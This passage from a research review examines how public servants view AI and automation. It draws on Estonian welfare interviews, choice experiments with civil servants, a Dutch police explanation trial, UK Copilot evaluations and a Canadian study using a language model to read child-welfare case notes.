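Interviews in Estonia show more clearly how the task affects officials' views. *Front-Line Public Servants’ Values and Perceptions of Process Automation*, a master's thesis by Huynh (2025), compared welfare staff who administer social benefits with those who provide social services. Both groups valued transparency, but they wanted different amounts of automation.

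Benefits staff mostly apply set criteria to standard data from linked state databases. Automated systems already do part of this work, including some eligibility checks and case assessments. Staff generally liked this because it was faster, reduced mistakes and applied the same rules to everyone. They were open to more automation as long as the data were good and clients could cope with digital systems.

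Social services staff deal with vulnerable people whose circumstances vary widely. Their systems mainly gather information and help with simple administration, while people still assess clients, plan their support and talk to them. The staff thought this division of work was about right. They worried that further automation would take away their professional discretion and contact with clients, and might cause unintended harm. They also said that existing systems could not interpret complicated lives or pick up on a client's nonverbal cues.

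These staff did want some help from technology. Interviewees suggested chatbots for routine questions, image recognition for documents in unusual formats, and automatic communication between agencies, none of which would decide what a client receives.

A specialist and a manager responsible for both benefits and social services made the same distinction. They said that more automation was possible in benefits because "many evaluations rely on strict and recurring criteria like income or residence", whereas social services require individual assessments. Temperament therefore cannot fully explain the contrast between staff in the two areas, although someone who enjoys applying rules may choose a job in benefits.

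The home-care application involves both kinds of work. Checking whether the woman's income is below the limit is a benefits task, and judging how well she manages on the stairs is a social services task. An official could sensibly want AI to fully automate the income check but only provide information for the rest. A survey question about "AI in home care" would not let that official give a separate answer for each task.

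Much of the automation praised by benefits staff need not involve AI. A program that compares an income with a legal limit applies a written rule and does not learn from past cases. People who like such a program might be much less keen on a tool that predicts which claimants are likely to commit fraud. Huynh's study is good evidence that officials treat rule-based work differently, but weaker evidence that they would trust AI to do it.

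In interviews for Britain's Office for National Statistics, public managers in more public-facing services tended to be more wary of AI. They were particularly uneasy about virtual assistants being the first point of contact for vulnerable people, such as mental health patients or victims of crime.

### Are officials defending their discretion?

Officials who have spent years learning to judge cases may not want software to do it for them. This would explain why social services staff, who have more discretion than benefits staff, want less automation. It could also explain why managers are keener on automation than staff are. When an agency builds a rule or a score into software, some of the power to decide moves from the caseworker to whoever designs and configures the system, and managers may gain some of that power.

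Work that involves a lot of discretion usually also involves a lot of contact with clients, but *Are case managers willing to entrust counseling tasks to artificial intelligence?* (2025) treats the two as separate influences. It tests whether case managers' willingness to entrust counselling tasks to AI support depends on how much discretion a task involves, how prominent client interaction is, or their own attitudes to technology.

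The Estonian interviews don't show whether officials mainly want to protect their discretion or mainly care about human contact, because social services involve more of both. Tasks that involve mainly one would help separate these motives. Officials who mainly want to protect their discretion should want to keep deciding from a file whether to pay for a client's training course, which involves no conversation. They should be willing to let an AI tool tell an anxious client which documents the law requires, which takes little discretion. Officials who mainly care about human contact should have the opposite preferences.

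If officials see algorithms as a threat to professional judgement, they should be less willing to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gives the same advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) compared the two in three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They set out to test the danger that people would defer more to the algorithm. They did not find this, and they report no special resistance to the algorithm either.

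This is some evidence against the idea that officials reject advice because it comes from a machine. But participants were free to ignore the advice, so they kept their discretion. Officials might follow an algorithm's recommendation as readily as a colleague's and still object strongly to letting an algorithm make the decision.

Officials can also keep some discretion under a new system. Huynh cites research from Norway in which social workers adapted digital systems or used other channels to get information that the systems left out. Another study found that such technology created new kinds of discretion, for example when caseworkers contacted clients through social media. Officials who expect to find ways around a system have less reason to oppose it when it is introduced.

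### Do they think the tool is unfit?

Officials who say that a tool cannot understand their clients may be right. That would explain well why opinions vary by task, since the database records a client's income and residence but not their tone of voice. It also fits the views of the British social workers in the study by Wassall and colleagues. All of them opposed using algorithms to make decisions about care, but several wanted AI to find suitable support services.

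A tool can also be unfit because nobody can explain its output. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, describes a Swedish interview study of professionals who assess how much support jobseekers need. Their reactions to AI were mostly negative. Poor transparency and interpretability, limited knowledge of AI, and a lack of involvement by the people concerned all worsened their attitudes. An official who has to tell a jobseeker why they will get less help cannot explain the decision with a score alone, even an accurate one.

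It is hard to tell from an interview whether an official doubts that a tool is fit for the job or wants to protect their own discretion. They might say "it doesn't understand my clients" in either case, and an official who was mostly protecting their own status would have good reason to talk about clients instead. Seeing an improved tool produce good results should make an official who doubted its accuracy more willing to use it, but not one who wants to keep control. Support rose during the Taiwanese simulation, which shows that experience can change opinions, but participants may have been responding to convenience rather than accuracy.

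Suitability for automation does not fully explain attitudes in Estonia, though. Benefits staff thought their work was well suited to automation and had little discretion to defend in an income check, but they still insisted on human oversight. One possible reason is that even simple rules can go wrong on a very large scale. Huynh lists about 70,000 incorrect automated decisions by Sweden's employment agency and 470,000 debt notices that Australia issued unlawfully on the basis of flawed automated assessments. Another possible reason is that someone has to be accountable for the result.

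### Do they fear blame?

The American officials whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed clearly feared blame, and lawyers had advised some of them not to build decision tools. In a doctoral dissertation, Kim (2024), who also worked on the Taiwanese simulation, stresses that responsibility, as well as efficiency, matters to public organisations. An official who shares that view could reject a time-saving tool if it is unclear who would be responsible for its errors.

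Fear of blame could make officials reluctant to adopt an AI tool and, once they have it, reluctant to disagree with it. Suppose that in 100 difficult cases a caseworker would make 20 mistakes by relying on their own judgement and 30 by following the tool. If managers blame the caseworker for every mistake, it is safer to ignore the tool. But if managers excuse half of the mistakes that come from following the tool, the caseworker gets blamed 15 times for following it and 20 times for ignoring it. This gives the caseworker a reason to follow the tool even though that leads to more mistakes.

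This affects how to interpret the most common condition officials set, that a person must make or check the final decision. Ten of the 13 policymakers in Los Angeles wanted people to stay involved in matching. This condition protects clients if the person has the time and knowledge to catch mistakes, but otherwise it mostly determines who gets blamed for them.

Research on automation in Swedish public agencies suggests that the second outcome is a real risk. Huynh recounts that managers tended to think about monitoring late, so the work surprised staff, who had to take responsibility for it without the right skills. Huynh adds that staff in automated processes may be there partly so that "blame can be attached to some living entity". A caseworker who had to approve 1,000 automated care decisions in a 40-hour week would have less than two and a half minutes for each, but would still be the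 person who signed them off.

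## Which features of a tool make officials more or less willing to use it?

The same official may welcome one tool and reject another that has no more authority. Experiments suggest that officials care most about whether a tool would serve clients well, and that they trust its advice more when it matches their own judgement. Explanations seem to matter less than complaints about opaque tools suggest. The evidence on liability and the chance to question a tool comes mainly from interviews, which show what people say matters to them but not how much it changes their choices.

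### Four factors in individual adoption

Yu and Talwalkar trace individual adoption to four factors, based on interviews with 16 people in the United States between October 2023 and October 2024. Only four of the 16 came from the public sector, all in public health and welfare, and two of the four were mainly researchers. The table gives an example of each factor from these four people.

| Factor | What it covers | Public sector example |
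|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker's background | Professional experience and personal preferences | One used AI for brainstorming but believed in writing everything personally |
| Perceptions of the model | Its flaws, trustworthiness and abilities | One thought AI's social media posts were at "an intern level" |
| Consequences for the decision-maker | Liability, reputation and workload | Two said that tools fitted badly into existing work |
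| Implications for others | Effects on the organisation and the people it serves | One feared that inaccurate or insensitive health messages would put people off |

These perceptions can change as models improve. One public health participant asked a model for vaccine analogies aimed at different communities, and it suggested a football match for Latino readers and a bulletproof vest for Black readers. When the participant tried again more recently, the model no longer made this mistake. An official who tried the model only once, before it improved, might still be avoiding it.

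The four factors are a useful checklist, but they are broad enough to cover almost any reason for using or avoiding a tool, and the interviews cannot show their relative importance. Yu and Talwalkar also recruited people with experience of AI, who may like it more than their colleagues.

### How a choice experiment ranks features

A choice experiment makes officials trade off a tool's features against each other, whereas in an interview they can say that accuracy, speed and colleagues' opinions all matter. Researchers describe two tools using the same list of features, vary the value of each feature at random, and ask which tool the official would choose. Here is an invented pair for an official who advises newly unemployed people.

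| Feature | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who get good advice | 9 in 10 | 7 in 10 |
| Time saved for the official | 1 hour a week | 5 hours a week |
| Colleagues' opinion | Most disapprove | Most approve |

An official who picks Tool A gives up four hours a week and colleagues' approval to get better advice for clients. One who picks Tool B might want the time, the approval or both, so we can learn little from a single choice. Suppose that many officials each see several pairs of tools with randomly assigned features. They choose tools that advise 9 in 10 clients well 65 per cent of the time, and tools that advise 7 in 10 well 35 per cent of the time. The other features are the same on average in both groups of tools, so better advice raises the chance of being chosen by 30 percentage points. If officials choose tools that save five hours 54 per cent of the time, and tools that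 save one hour 46 per cent of the time, the extra time raises the chance by only 8 points.

Asking someone to choose between two tools does not show whether they would accept either one. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) used this method with job applicants and addressed the problem by also asking them to rate how acceptable each system was.

König and Weißmüller (2025), in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, ran a preregistered choice experiment on client contact that normally calls for empathy, which officials are especially reluctant to hand over. They collected 3,000 observations from 300 serving German civil servants to test the influence of efficiency gains, features of the AI and the organisation's norms. The AI's ability to serve clients well clearly mattered most, while efficiency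 and norms had some effect.

This suggests that officials' reluctance to use AI for such work depends at least partly on how good the tool is, not only on a wish to protect their discretion.

König and Weißmüller conclude that willingness to delegate depends more on public service motivation, the wish to serve the public, than on self-serving gains in efficiency. This is plausible, but the two motives are hard to separate. An official might want to save five hours a week to see more clients, or want a tool that serves clients well because it reduces complaints. Officials may also want to appear public-spirited, even in an anonymous survey.

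The ranking of features in a choice experiment also depends on the range of values researchers include for each feature. In the invented example, saving time looks unimportant partly because the most a tool can save is five hours. If some tools saved 20 hours, saving time might matter more than the quality of advice.

### Evidence that a tool works

Officials who want a tool that serves clients well need a way to tell whether it does. This is easy for some tasks. One of Yu and Talwalkar's public health participants was comfortable asking AI for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula fails when you type it in. But a caseworker who sees a child's risk score may wait two years to find out what happened, and even then one case is little evidence of whether the score was any good.

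Formal evaluations can fill this gap, but a good result does not guarantee that people will keep using the tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people with complicated benefit programmes such as Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme. In a randomised trial, the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 per cent, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. Nava, the company that developed it, says the trial involved 125 caseworkers and used hypothetical questions based on real experiences. However, use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week workplace pilot.

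The trial measured whether the chatbot's answers made caseworkers more accurate, not whether evidence of accuracy made them more willing to use the tool. The decline in use is harder to interpret because it did not come from a randomised comparison. Caseworkers may have lost interest, found the tool awkward to use, or learned the rules well enough to need it less. The evaluation concludes that adoption needs continuing support from the organisation.

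### Do explanations help?

Seven of the 16 people Yu and Talwalkar interviewed, including two from the public sector, raised concerns that AI is opaque or that its mistakes are hard to spot. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports similar complaints from the Swedish professionals who assess jobseekers. An obvious remedy is to have the tool explain its advice.

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help seal off the area. For each crime, a mock AI tool, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two locations. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location most would expect. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expected the offenders to escape in a fast car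 by the motorway.

The experiment randomly varied whether the tool recommended the expected location and whether it gave a reason. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings across 294 responses.

| Recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected location | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Expected location | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Trust was about 0.38 points lower when the tool recommended the unexpected location. It was about 0.13 points higher with explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but the researchers did not randomise trust, so something else could explain that link.

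Officers' average trust in unexpected recommendations was above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already think. Their conclusion that prior knowledge matters far more than explanations is also too strong. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from −0.13 to 0.40 points, so explanations could matter about as much as whether the advice agrees with the officer's own view. A larger experiment would be needed to tell whether they do.

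The researchers also interpret the result as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing view. But an unbiased officer with good judgement would also trust the tool more when it agreed with them. Suppose the officer and the tool each pick the right location 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They are right 94 per cent of the time when they agree, but the tool is right only half the time when they disagree.

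A tool bought to correct staff's mistakes can do so only when it disagrees with staff, which is when they trust it least. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers in Douglas County explained away such disagreements.

The explanations in the police experiment may also have been too simple to change anyone's mind. The explanation for the motorway recommendation was that robbers "often flee via the highway", which the officers already knew. An explanation might have more effect if it told them something new, such as a pattern in recent robberies. But persuasive explanations are not always helpful. Selten and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led people to follow incorrect advice, which an agency would wrongly count as a success if it measured only trust.

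People in different jobs may also need different explanations. For a master's thesis, *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm*, Rajiv (2023) interviewed 16 people at two Dutch national agencies with supervisory roles. They were managers, data scientists, and specialists who used or might use the tools. Rajiv found that each group needed a different kind of explanation. For example, an inspector might ask why a tool had flagged a particular company, while a manager might ask why the agency should use the tool at all. The police experiment tested only the first kind, which explains an individual recommendation to the person using it.

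Many of the AI tools at these agencies worked technically but never came into wider use. Rajiv attributes this to organisational, human and technical problems, some of which better explanations could not solve. Rajiv also notes that many public bodies use models that are not especially complex. There, the hard part may be agreeing on what the tool is for and who is responsible for it.

### The chance to question a tool

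An explanation gives an official the reasons that the tool's developers thought would be useful. If the official could question the tool, they could raise their own doubts. For instance, a caseworker could ask whether a family's risk score would fall if a violent relative had moved out.

One legal expert told Yu and Talwalkar that courts used to hear from probation officers about whether someone was likely to reoffend, and that a defence lawyer could cross-examine those officers but cannot cross-examine a score. Similarly, a participant from medicine said that doctors are used to discussing difficult cases with colleagues, but many AI tools give a single recommendation with no opportunity to ask about it.

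Three participants spoke more favourably of chatbots because they allow a conversation, but these participants worked in journalism and medicine, so officials may not feel the same way. The interviews didn't test whether being able to ask questions makes people more likely to use a tool or better at spotting its errors. A chatbot can give a convincing defence of a wrong answer, and an official who found the conversation reassuring might check it less carefully.

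### Time saved and jobs lost

In a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, 79 per cent of those who had used AI said it had improved their productivity. Only 29 per cent said it had increased what was expected of them, so most did not report losing the benefit to higher demands.

These are users' opinions, not measurements of time saved. These questions went to former as well as current AI users, which is a strength, but not to people who had never tried AI. All respondents came from Prolific, an online platform whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology.

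Saving time can also mean needing fewer staff, which may put managers off. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom, drawn from managers in general, not specifically public officials. Each watched one of three videos, all about two minutes long. The first summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, the second summarised evidence that it replaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

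The video about replacing workers reduced managers' intentions to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who watched it scored below the neutral group's average. They also saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI, and these two changes seem to have contributed about equally to this drop. They planned to employ slightly fewer staff too, so they were not simply favoring staff over AI. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the video made managers more inclined to keep things as they were.

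The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and the results rule out an average effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Over 70 per cent of the managers already felt positive about AI, so the video may have told most of them little they didn't already believe. It did increase advocacy among managers less familiar with AI.

The researchers assigned the videos at random, so this is good evidence that the messages changed what managers said they intended to do. But the researchers asked about those intentions straight after the video, and the effect might fade before managers next make a real decision.

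Public managers might also react differently, especially in services that struggle to fill jobs, such as homeless services in Los Angeles. A manager with 20 empty posts has less reason to fear a labour-saving tool than one who would have to dismiss 20 people.

### Liability for mistakes

A participant from medicine told Yu and Talwalkar that a doctor who pays for expensive malpractice insurance would not want instructions from an algorithm unless its makers accepted liability. Some AI suppliers have offered to compensate law firms for losses caused by a chatbot's errors, but the lawyer remains responsible to the client. A similar compensation clause in a government contract might reassure the finance department but do little for the caseworker whose name is on the decision.

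The risk also depends on what people use AI for. Yu and Talwalkar compared how several professions use AI to find and analyse information. They thought a lawyer who missed an important document could face serious legal consequences, while a journalist or public-sector worker might get only a mild reprimand for a mistake at the research stage. Officials who are willing to use AI for research may therefore refuse to use it for a decision that could end up in court.

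Officials' fears about public blame may be exaggerated. In two pre-registered experiments with three representative samples of the American public, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether an algorithm's advice changes how much people blame a judge for a decision. They found no support for the effects they expected, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm. But officials also answer to managers, courts and journalists, who may be less forgiving.

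None of this shows how much liability changes officials' own choices. *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats' Preferences for the use of AI* (Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with German and Swiss municipal officials that should help answer this. The first tests whether officials will turn down a more efficient tool if it would lead to job losses, and how they weigh fairness and accountability against avoiding blame. The second tests whether officials facing a risky, unpopular decision will want to hand it to AI to reduce their own responsibility. If they do, the threat of blame could make AI more attractive in some situations and less attractive in others. The researchers were still collecting data in April 2026.

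### Endorsement by the organisation

Official approval may make a tool seem safer to use. A participant from medicine told Yu and Talwalkar that clinicians had shown little interest in AI at first but were becoming more curious. The participant also said people were trying a secure language model their institution had introduced across the hospital. But the technology had improved over the same period, so the hospital's support may not explain the growing interest.

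Approval is clearly not necessary for individual use. The table shows figures from the 2025 survey of public sector workers.

| Region | Have used generative AI at work (%) | Say their organisation has adopted AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84 | Just over 50 |
| United States | 70 | 32 |
| European Union | 65 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 55 | 36 |

South Africa comes first on both measures, as one would expect if endorsement encouraged use. But British workers were almost twice as likely as those in the EU to say that their organisation had adopted AI, and less likely to have used generative AI themselves. The samples differ too much for these comparisons to show whether endorsement encourages use. For instance, 41 per cent of EU respondents were under 30, compared with 12 per cent of British respondents, and younger workers used AI more.

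Experiments can separate the effect of endorsement from such differences. The German choice experiment found that organisational norms had some effect on willingness to delegate, though much less than the quality of service to clients. Choi, Jo and Schnell (2026), in *Value alignment in the public sector*, registered a larger trial, with a planned 1,800 participants, to study the behaviour of frontline workers. It could show whether management style matters too.

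One trial tests whether officials are more willing to rely on an AI tool when its stated values match an organisation's management style. Participants read about an organisation with a bureaucratic, innovative or participatory management style, and about a tool presented in one of four ways, each emphasising different values. An innovative manager might, for example, find it easier to win support for a tool presented as innovative than for one presented as a way to enforce rules.

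If the 1,800 participants are split evenly, each of the 12 combinations will have 150. That is enough to reliably detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between two combinations, but the trial could easily miss smaller differences. Fieldwork was due to run from 21 May to 22 June 2026. Choi and colleagues last updated the registry entry on 3 June and have not posted any results there.

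## Do officials judge generative AI differently from tools that score people?

Officials seem to accept generative AI more readily than tools that score people, as long as they use it for drafting, searching and summarising. They become much warier once its output reaches clients or affects decisions about them. This conclusion comes mostly from comparing separate studies, because few researchers have asked the same officials about both kinds of tool.

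### Use before approval

Staff can start using a generative AI chatbot before anyone has approved it, whereas caseworkers can consult a risk score only after their agency has installed it. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024) contrasts this kind of adoption with the usual central procurement and suggests that it could change public sector work from the "bottom up".

A director can veto a risk score they dislike, as one did in the study by Kawakami and colleagues, but staff may keep using chatbots on their own phones even if the director bans them. Some staff will also have used a chatbot for months before a researcher asks their opinion of it, whereas officials asked about a proposed score usually have to imagine it.

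Using generative AI to draft documents can be as risky as using AI to score people. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no training in AI and used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The worker pasted in confidential family details and did not notice that the text understated signs of danger. Nobody had given the chatbot a role in deciding the case, but the court could have relied on what it wrote.

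### What senior Australian officials would accept

For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 federal, state and territory agencies between November 2024 and January 2025. Interviews averaged 33 minutes. They looked for people who knew about generative AI in policy work through public websites, referrals and professional networks.

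Opinions ranged widely. One enthusiast asked, "Why improve the candle when you could use a light bulb?" Others thought the technology was overhyped and would bring large risks for little change. One participant described senior colleagues pretending that AI would go away. Those colleagues probably would not have qualified for an interview, so the most hesitant officials appear mainly in other people's accounts.

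Almost all participants expected generative AI to help public servants rather than replace them. They were most comfortable with internal, administrative uses, such as taking minutes, finding files and writing first drafts of briefings. Some agencies had used it to summarise responses to public consultations, and staff also summarised the responses by hand as a check. Others had AI assistants that helped call centre staff find the right policy.

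Officials in agencies that dealt with clients or held sensitive data were more worried than those in central agencies. Exceptions included health professionals who recorded consultations and had AI write up the notes.

Participants' main condition was that a person should remain responsible for decisions, partly because many Australian laws require a specific officer to make them. But human oversight may not be enough if staff defer to a tool because, as one participant put it, "maybe it knows something that I don't". Many participants also wanted tools that ran on a secure government platform, since some products store data overseas.

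Officials also have some concerns about generative AI that rarely come up with risk scores. Junior staff learn policy work partly by taking minutes and writing first drafts, so automating these tasks could leave them with less practice. One participant feared that removing the routine work would make the remaining jobs more psychologically demanding. Others worried about licence fees for thousands of staff, or the energy and water that data centres use.

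Agencies were also cautious because of Robodebt, an older automated scheme in Australia that issued unlawful debt notices. Many participants brought it up, although it did not involve generative AI and one thought most of its problems were "at a human level". It had damaged confidence in the government's ability to oversee technology.

This caution did not stop unapproved use. One participant paid for a ChatGPT subscription and used it for work on a personal iPad. Another said that staff were getting Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, but not ChatGPT or Claude, which some used at home and found more capable. In *GenAI opportunities and risks for the Australian public service*, their own summary of the research, Dickinson, Hart and colleagues also worry that people who use banned tools may get no guidance on using them safely.

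The Australian Government has since moved towards wider access. In *The Vision*, it promises every federal public servant training, clear guidance and access to generative AI tools, with the work scheduled from July 2025 to December 2026.

In interviews in spring and summer 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, 12 Scottish Government employees, academics and people from AI and data organisations described limited uses of AI in the government, such as automating processes and finding patterns in data, with people in control. They attributed the limited use to wariness, ethical concerns and a shortage of expertise and good data. A public register of AI in the Scottish public sector had only three entries late that year. The interviews covered AI of all kinds, so they do not show how officials felt about chatbots in particular.

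### Using it without trusting it

By late 2026 many Scottish public servants were using generative AI every week. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey of 130 staff by the technology publication FutureScot, in which 52 per cent used their organisation's approved AI tools at least weekly and another 23 per cent occasionally. Nearly all of these users had Copilot. Yet respondents' average trust in AI was 4.5 out of 10, and 89 per cent distrusted it because it tends to make things up.

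Staff can use generative AI often without trusting it much because they can check a draft letter before sending it. A risk score is much harder to check. But checking takes time, and one respondent complained that making users do it "removes a great deal of the point of AI".

The survey also provides a rare comparison of how one group of staff viewed different uses of AI. They were willing to let AI draft a letter but much less willing to give it power over someone's benefits or care. This suggests that officials judge AI more by what it does than by the technology behind it.

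Another 15 per cent had approved tools but chose not to use them. These 20 people gave AI an average of 1.7 out of 10 for trust, so having access had not led them to trust it. Of all respondents, 21 per cent used unapproved tools for work at least occasionally. Nearly one in five of those who said their organisation's rules were clear did so too, so some staff were evidently breaking rules they understood.

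The sample is small, and people who follow a technology publication probably have stronger views on AI than their colleagues. Surveys of British civil servants are larger but have a similar problem. *The Alternative People Survey 2026* (2026), by the think tank Re:State, received 1,747 responses and found that AI use had risen from 30 to 82 per cent in a year. According to Civil Service World's *Alternative People Survey 2026 launches* (2026), the survey was anonymous and open to any civil servant who wanted to answer. Different people may therefore have replied each year.

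The government's People Survey is a useful check because it received 343,961 responses. In autumn 2025, 27 per cent of civil servants said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026). The share was 57 per cent at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but only 6.5 per cent at the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service. A small survey that sampled only the courts service one year and only the science department the next would show a rise of about 50 points even if nobody had changed how they worked. Such an extreme switch is very unlikely, so AI use among civil servants has probably risen a lot, but perhaps by less than the 52 points that Re:State found.

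An earlier survey by Oliver Giesecke for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, covered more than 1,000 civil servants in twelve American states. A quarter of them used generative AI for work. The share was 71 per cent among university staff but 13 per cent or less among social workers, police and prison officers, so the average depends heavily on which occupations were in the sample.

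More than 70 per cent said they had had formal training in generative AI, which is surprisingly high given how few used it. The survey may have attracted people who were unusually interested in AI, or the question may have gone to only some respondents. Even so, 51 per cent did not know whether their employer had a policy on generative AI.

Learners on courses run by InnovateUS, an American organisation that has trained more than 250,000 public servants, had similar difficulties. According to Reboot Democracy, they needed help understanding how AI fits their jobs, learning to use it, and knowing what is allowed. People who enrol may be keener on AI than their colleagues, or may enrol because they are unsure of the rules, so their answers cannot show how common this uncertainty is among all public servants.

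Officials can use AI and still be unhappy with how their employers introduce it. Markson (2026) reports in *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says* that two-thirds of officials surveyed by the Fabian Society, a think tank, and the FDA, a civil service union, wanted more influence over how AI is introduced.

### What the Copilot trials measured

In autumn 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations a paid version of Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the results for the whole group. Two participating departments published their own evaluations: the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

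| Evaluation | Evidence | Time | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 users' survey answers | 26 minutes saved a day | 7.7 out of 10 for the tool |
| Work and Pensions | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes saved a day | Job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users', on a 7-point scale |
| Business and Trade | 300 users' diaries, plus interviews and observed tasks | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of better productivity | 72 per cent satisfied with the tool |

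The two headline figures for time saved are not directly comparable. The Government Digital Service asked users to choose a range for the time they saved each day, such as "more than an hour", and then averaged the midpoints, with no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions compared users with non-users, adjusting for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. Its 19-minute figure seems to be an average across eight tasks, not a daily total, because the estimated saving on searching for information alone was 26 minutes.

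The Department for Business and Trade also counted wasted and additional work. Suppose an official uses Copilot for three tasks.

| Task | Estimated minutes without Copilot | Minutes with Copilot | Simple saving | Adjusted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary that the official uses | 40 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Email draft that the official discards | 20 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Image the official would not otherwise have made | 30 | 8 | 22 | −8 |
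| Total | 90 | 33 | 57 | 7 |

The simple method shows a saving of 57 minutes, and the department's method shows 7 minutes. The department's adjusted figure accounts more realistically for discarded drafts, but it counts all additional work as a loss. That would understate Copilot's benefit if, for example, an official used it to summarise an important report they would otherwise have had no time to read.

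The department also found that licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. If that were typical of the wider trial, each action would need to save about 23 minutes to produce a daily saving of 26 minutes. It is more likely that heavy users were overrepresented among those who answered the wider survey. Staff made slides about seven minutes faster with Copilot, but the slides were of lower quality and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

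High satisfaction is easier to establish than higher productivity, though relying on volunteers may have inflated the satisfaction ratings. The Department for Business and Trade checked for this by giving about 30 per cent of its licences to randomly chosen staff, and found no significant difference between their satisfaction and the volunteers'. But the randomly chosen staff supplied only 18 per cent of the diaries, or about 54, and those who disliked the tool may have been less likely to reply. Some participants in the trial said they used Copilot less if their colleagues or managers were hesitant about it.

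These results apply mainly to office work, because the Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres. In the wider trial, policy staff found that Copilot handled nuance and conflicting sources poorly, and some were unsure whether using it was appropriate at all.

### Reading case files in child welfare

A language model can attempt both to summarise a meeting and to judge whether a family is making progress, but these are very different tasks. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested the second use with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency was worried that some families stayed involved with it for too long, and it wanted to know why.

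Each family had a plan listing activities, such as learning to control anger. The researchers gave a language model 6,031 notes from 100 past cases and asked it whether each note showed work or progress on an activity in the family's plan. They used a small version of Llama 3.1, which could run on local computers without sending confidential notes elsewhere. One researcher read and labelled every note, and consulted two co-authors from the agency on unclear ones.

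They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 if the model and the researcher agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree. In cases lasting up to 145 days, they agreed on 80.4 per cent of notes. Chance alone would have produced about 50.5 per cent, so kappa was 0.60. It fell to 0.40 in cases lasting 233 to 387 days and was 0.47 in those lasting longer. The tool was therefore least reliable on the long cases that the agency most wanted to understand.

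Some of the model's mistakes were technical. It missed a reference to psychiatric care because it did not recognise a hospital's acronym, and it tended to treat any mention of "support" as progress on a support plan. Removing people's names to protect their privacy also made it harder for the model to tell which parent a note was about. A stronger model, or one with more information about local services, would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

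Other disagreements were about what counts as progress. One plan called for separated parents to work with a family mediator, but their caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating instead. The co-authors from the agency said managers might not count this as progress, because mediation was outside the caseworker's job. But they acknowledged that it could also count, because caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. A better model could not settle this, because staff disagree about the right answer.

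Plans also go out of date. In the longest cases, new problems such as substance use or a parent's arrest often became more urgent than the original goals. A manager who saw little recorded progress might wrongly conclude that the caseworker was neglecting the family.

The agency's co-authors saw potential in language models as an aid to decisions. But they had helped design the research, and no caseworkers used the tool on current cases, so their view is weak evidence of what frontline staff would accept. The study does show how a tool for reading text can end up being used to judge people. If managers used the tool's output to decide which cases to close, caseworkers would have many of the same reasons to object as they do to a risk score.

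### Should policymakers use simulated people?

Generative AI can also simulate how people might respond to a policy. A language model generates the choices of many imaginary people, and policymakers can change a rule and see how the results differ. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, presented at a workshop in April 2026, Luo, Arora and Guirado argue that governments should accept strict limits before such simulations inform important decisions.

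They have two main worries. One is misuse, since a simulation of immigrants' behaviour could help a government design better support or plan more effective deportations. The other is that nobody can fully check a simulation of a policy that never happened. Historical records are a poor way to check simulations of marginalised groups, because past discrimination may have shaped the behaviour they record. Once a doubtful result enters an official document, later policymakers may treat it as fact.

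Luo and colleagues therefore propose three preconditions:

- Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings. Developers should check them against what those communities report and state clearly what they leave out.
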